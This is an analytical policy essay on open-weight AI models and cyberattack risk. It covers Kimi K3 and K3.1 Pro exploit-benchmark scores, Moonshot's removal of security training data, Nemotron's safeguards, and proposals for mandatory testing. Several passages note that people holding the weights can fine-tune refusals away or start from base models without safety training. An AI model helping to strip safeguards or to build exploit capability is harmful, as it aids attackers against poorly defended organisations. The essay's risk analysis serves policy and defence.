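A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban a customer, or fix a weakness for everyone at once. None of this works once the weights are on other people's machines. Hedlin (2026) also warns in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily.

These weaknesses were tolerable when open models couldn't do much harm. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. It warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, relays AISI's advice that defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best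 hacking skills may become available without the same safeguards.

Open models' absolute ability to carry out cyberattacks has risen quickly too. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025. In Irregular's tests, K3 was much more reliable on long attacks than the open models the company had tried before. It kept track of what it had done, recovered from failed approaches and more often turned a partial finding into a confirmed result. It still fell short in vulnerability research, where it did relevant work but never achieved a confirmed security impact.

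Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position on 27 July. He wrote that it had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

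Amodei disagreed with the letter. He doubted that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while a vaccine programme takes years even in the best case.

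Anthropic sells closed models and has an obvious interest in how Washington treats open ones, but it opposes a ban, which goes against that interest. Biology is also a real difficulty for the signatories, because their examples of defence come from software, where a defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and then fix it. Protecting a population against a new virus takes much longer.

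### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking lessons

Moonshot tried to reduce this risk in October, before it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. According to Andreas Maier's newsletter post on the model (2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

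Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as Node.js and the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. To pass, it must make the program run code of the model's choosing with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026) gives the results for four models in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

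| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this is a small obstacle to an attacker, who can try again. Moonshot gave the version with the security material up to three attempts at each task. If the released model also had three, every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, its 81% success rate would imply about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would be enough to make up for the missing material. In practice, some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, so the removal hinders attackers somewhat more than this calculation suggests.

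Data removal is harder to undo than training a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a little fine-tuning can undo the refusal. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it. But K3.1 Pro learned most of its hacking ability from material that wasn't removed, presumably ordinary programming. Understanding why a program crashes helps people both repair software and attack it, so a developer probably can't remove much more of this ability without making the model worse at coding.

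The jump from 33.3% to 81% is more worrying than the size of the cut. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes its gains to using much more computing power in that training. Anyone could already download K3's weights in July, so a government or large company with enough chips could have trained K3 further in a similar way and left the security material in. Testing a model only at release can miss capabilities that others could add later.

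According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company argues that K3.1 Pro meets this standard because it trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot ran the tests itself, and Maier points out that outsiders can't check the comparison.

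The misuse risk from a new open model also depends mostly on whether it is more dangerous than the open models criminals already have. Closed models are the wrong comparison because a criminal who asks Claude to write an attack may be refused or lose the account, whereas nobody monitors a private copy of Kimi. An open model can therefore give criminals something new even if it trails the best closed ones.

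By that standard, Moonshot's cut may have mattered more than its size suggests. With the security material, K3.1 Pro would have beaten DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best open models at the time, by almost five points. Without it, K3.1 Pro scored almost five points lower. So on this one test, the removal kept the release from advancing what anyone could download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that Moonshot then posted the weights on Hugging Face as planned.

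### What does an American release add?

The argument from competition is also easiest to assess by the added risk of a release, which is the harm that people could do with the new model but not with those already public. Suppose Nvidia published a model exactly as capable as K3.1 Pro, at the same size and price. Criminals could already use K3.1 Pro, so the extra harm would be close to zero, while law-abiding users would gain an American option. A rule that stopped Nvidia but not Moonshot would then leave the United States worse off without protecting anyone.

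Some writers go further and want the government to encourage American releases. Hedlin argues that the United States will lose the field to China unless it makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, so whether this one would be safe depends on its conditions.

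This reasoning doesn't justify releasing a model more capable than any already public, because nobody could have downloaded an equivalent before. An American developer only needs to match Kimi to offer an alternative to it. But new models come out every few months, so a developer that always waited for a Chinese company to publish first would always be slightly behind, and customers with difficult work would have little reason to switch.

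If both sides treated a model slightly better than the best public one as harmless, each release would make the next one look acceptable. An American model slightly better than Kimi would become the new baseline for Moonshot, and Moonshot's reply would become the baseline for Nvidia. After ten such steps, the public could have a very dangerous model even though no single release seemed to add much risk.

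Publishing American model weights also helps China. Many Chinese developers began by building on Meta's Llama, and the Chinese military could download an American open model as easily as an American hospital could. Amodei thinks the main danger is that an authoritarian government will get ahead of the United States in AI, and he considers it irrelevant whether that government's models are open. Anyone who shares this concern should be wary of giving China a better model than it can build. The best American open models are currently behind the best Chinese ones, so this objection would apply if they took the lead, as supporters of a counterweight hope they will.

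Models with equal test scores can also pose different risks. Kimi needs a rack of data-centre hardware, so most individual criminals can't use it unless they rent access from a company that might notice them. An equally skilled model that ran on a desktop computer would give the same abilities to far more people, and a faster one would let an attacker make more attempts in a day. Nvidia is best at making models smaller and faster, so regulators who looked only at capability could overlook the main way a Nemotron model might add to the danger.

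### Nemotron's safeguards

Nvidia's current models raise few of these problems because they are weak at this kind of work. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.5% on Terminal-Bench 4 in Artificial Analysis' tests, while Moonshot reports 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis and Moonshot tested under different conditions, and the benchmark measures general command-line work rather than hacking. Even so, a criminal with access to Kimi would have little reason to use Ultra.

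Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super to resist attempts to bypass its safety training. This should help a bank whose customers try to trick its chatbot, but it does little against someone who has the weights and can fine-tune the refusals away. That person could also start from the published base model, which never had this training.

Nvidia's openness makes its models easier to modify for any purpose. The training material that helped Drayson build Jupiter-N cheaply could also help a malicious developer build something else. That risk is acceptable for a model as limited as Super, but it would be greater for a more capable model.

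Resistance to trick prompts would therefore be poor evidence that a much stronger Nemotron was safe to publish. Testers would need to measure how well the model could hack, or help with biological weapons, after a determined person had tried to remove its safeguards and train it further. Nvidia would also need to decide in advance which test results would make it withhold the weights. Moonshot's principle is a rough version of such a rule, and Nvidia could easily copy Moonshot's comparison of the model with and without the security material. Nvidia already publishes more about its training data than Moonshot does, so outsiders could check some of the work.

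### Defenders, and dependence on a few companies

Open models help defenders. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in to its systems. Moonshot argues that such models let more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Nvidia and dozens of other companies similarly warned in a second statement on 27 July that blanket restrictions "would weaken defensive capacity". The law firm Mishcon de Reya says that professionals need open models for authorised security testing and analysing sensitive data.

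Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how fast the defenders act. A large company with a security team can use a new model to find its own flaws and fix them within days. A small clinic with old software can't, and may not install a fix even when somebody else has written it. Tests by UK AISI and CAISI suggest that Kimi K3 could attack a weakly defended network like the clinic's without human help. A staggered release would help by giving defenders a powerful model some months before everyone else. Developers can do this with a closed service or by delaying the weights, but not once the weights are published.

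Relying on a few closed providers is also risky. When Anthropic's models went offline in the summer, customers who had built products on them had to wait or switch, whereas anyone running an open model on their own servers could have carried on. The US government forced the shutdown, so a foreign ministry has particular reason to take this risk seriously. Mishcon de Reya also warns that restricting access could favour the large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

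But an open model doesn't have to be the most capable one to protect against a shutdown. A company that suddenly loses access to Claude is much better off with a model that is six months behind than with nothing. Open models can also compete on price without being the best, since most routine work doesn't need the best model. A rule that delayed or blocked only the few most dangerous releases would therefore preserve most of what the signatories want from open weights. The exception is abilities comparable to an attacker's, which they say defenders need. Giving defenders early access would partly meet that need.

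### Testing instead of an exemption

Amodei instead proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country, with an exemption for weaker models from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya also wants rules based on capability and risk rather than openness alone. Under such a system, a test of hacking ability would presumably find little to worry about in a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia could therefore publish it with little trouble, and lighter rules would substantially benefit only the most dangerous open models.

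Regulators can require the same tests for open and closed models but set stricter limits for open ones. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests indicated, its owner can restrict it the same day. The developer of an open model can't recall the weights once they are published, so regulators have good reason to demand a larger margin of safety before release. The letter's signatories would probably object that this treats closed models as safer by default. It treats them as easier to correct, which the signatories concede when they write that published weights are beyond the developer's control.

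Testing need not delay American developers much. AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot also waited twelve days after unveiling K3.1 Pro to publish it. A thorough test, with attempts to retrain the model, would take longer. But the best American open model was about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December, so a few weeks of testing wouldn't decide who leads.

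The strongest objection is that American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If Washington blocked a dangerous American model and a Chinese company published an equivalent a month later, the world would face the same danger with one fewer alternative. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks limited cooperation with China on preventing biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Until there is an agreement, an American rule probably could not prevent the most dangerous open models, but it could delay them, which would give defenders time to find and fix flaws.

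Chinese developers may also be more cautious than this objection implies. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability even though no American rule required it to. In mid-October China proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone can download. If Beijing did apply it to open weights, future Chinese models might be worse at hacking than American models of the same general ability. American developers could then no longer assume that a Chinese equivalent was already public, and would have to show that their own releases were safe.
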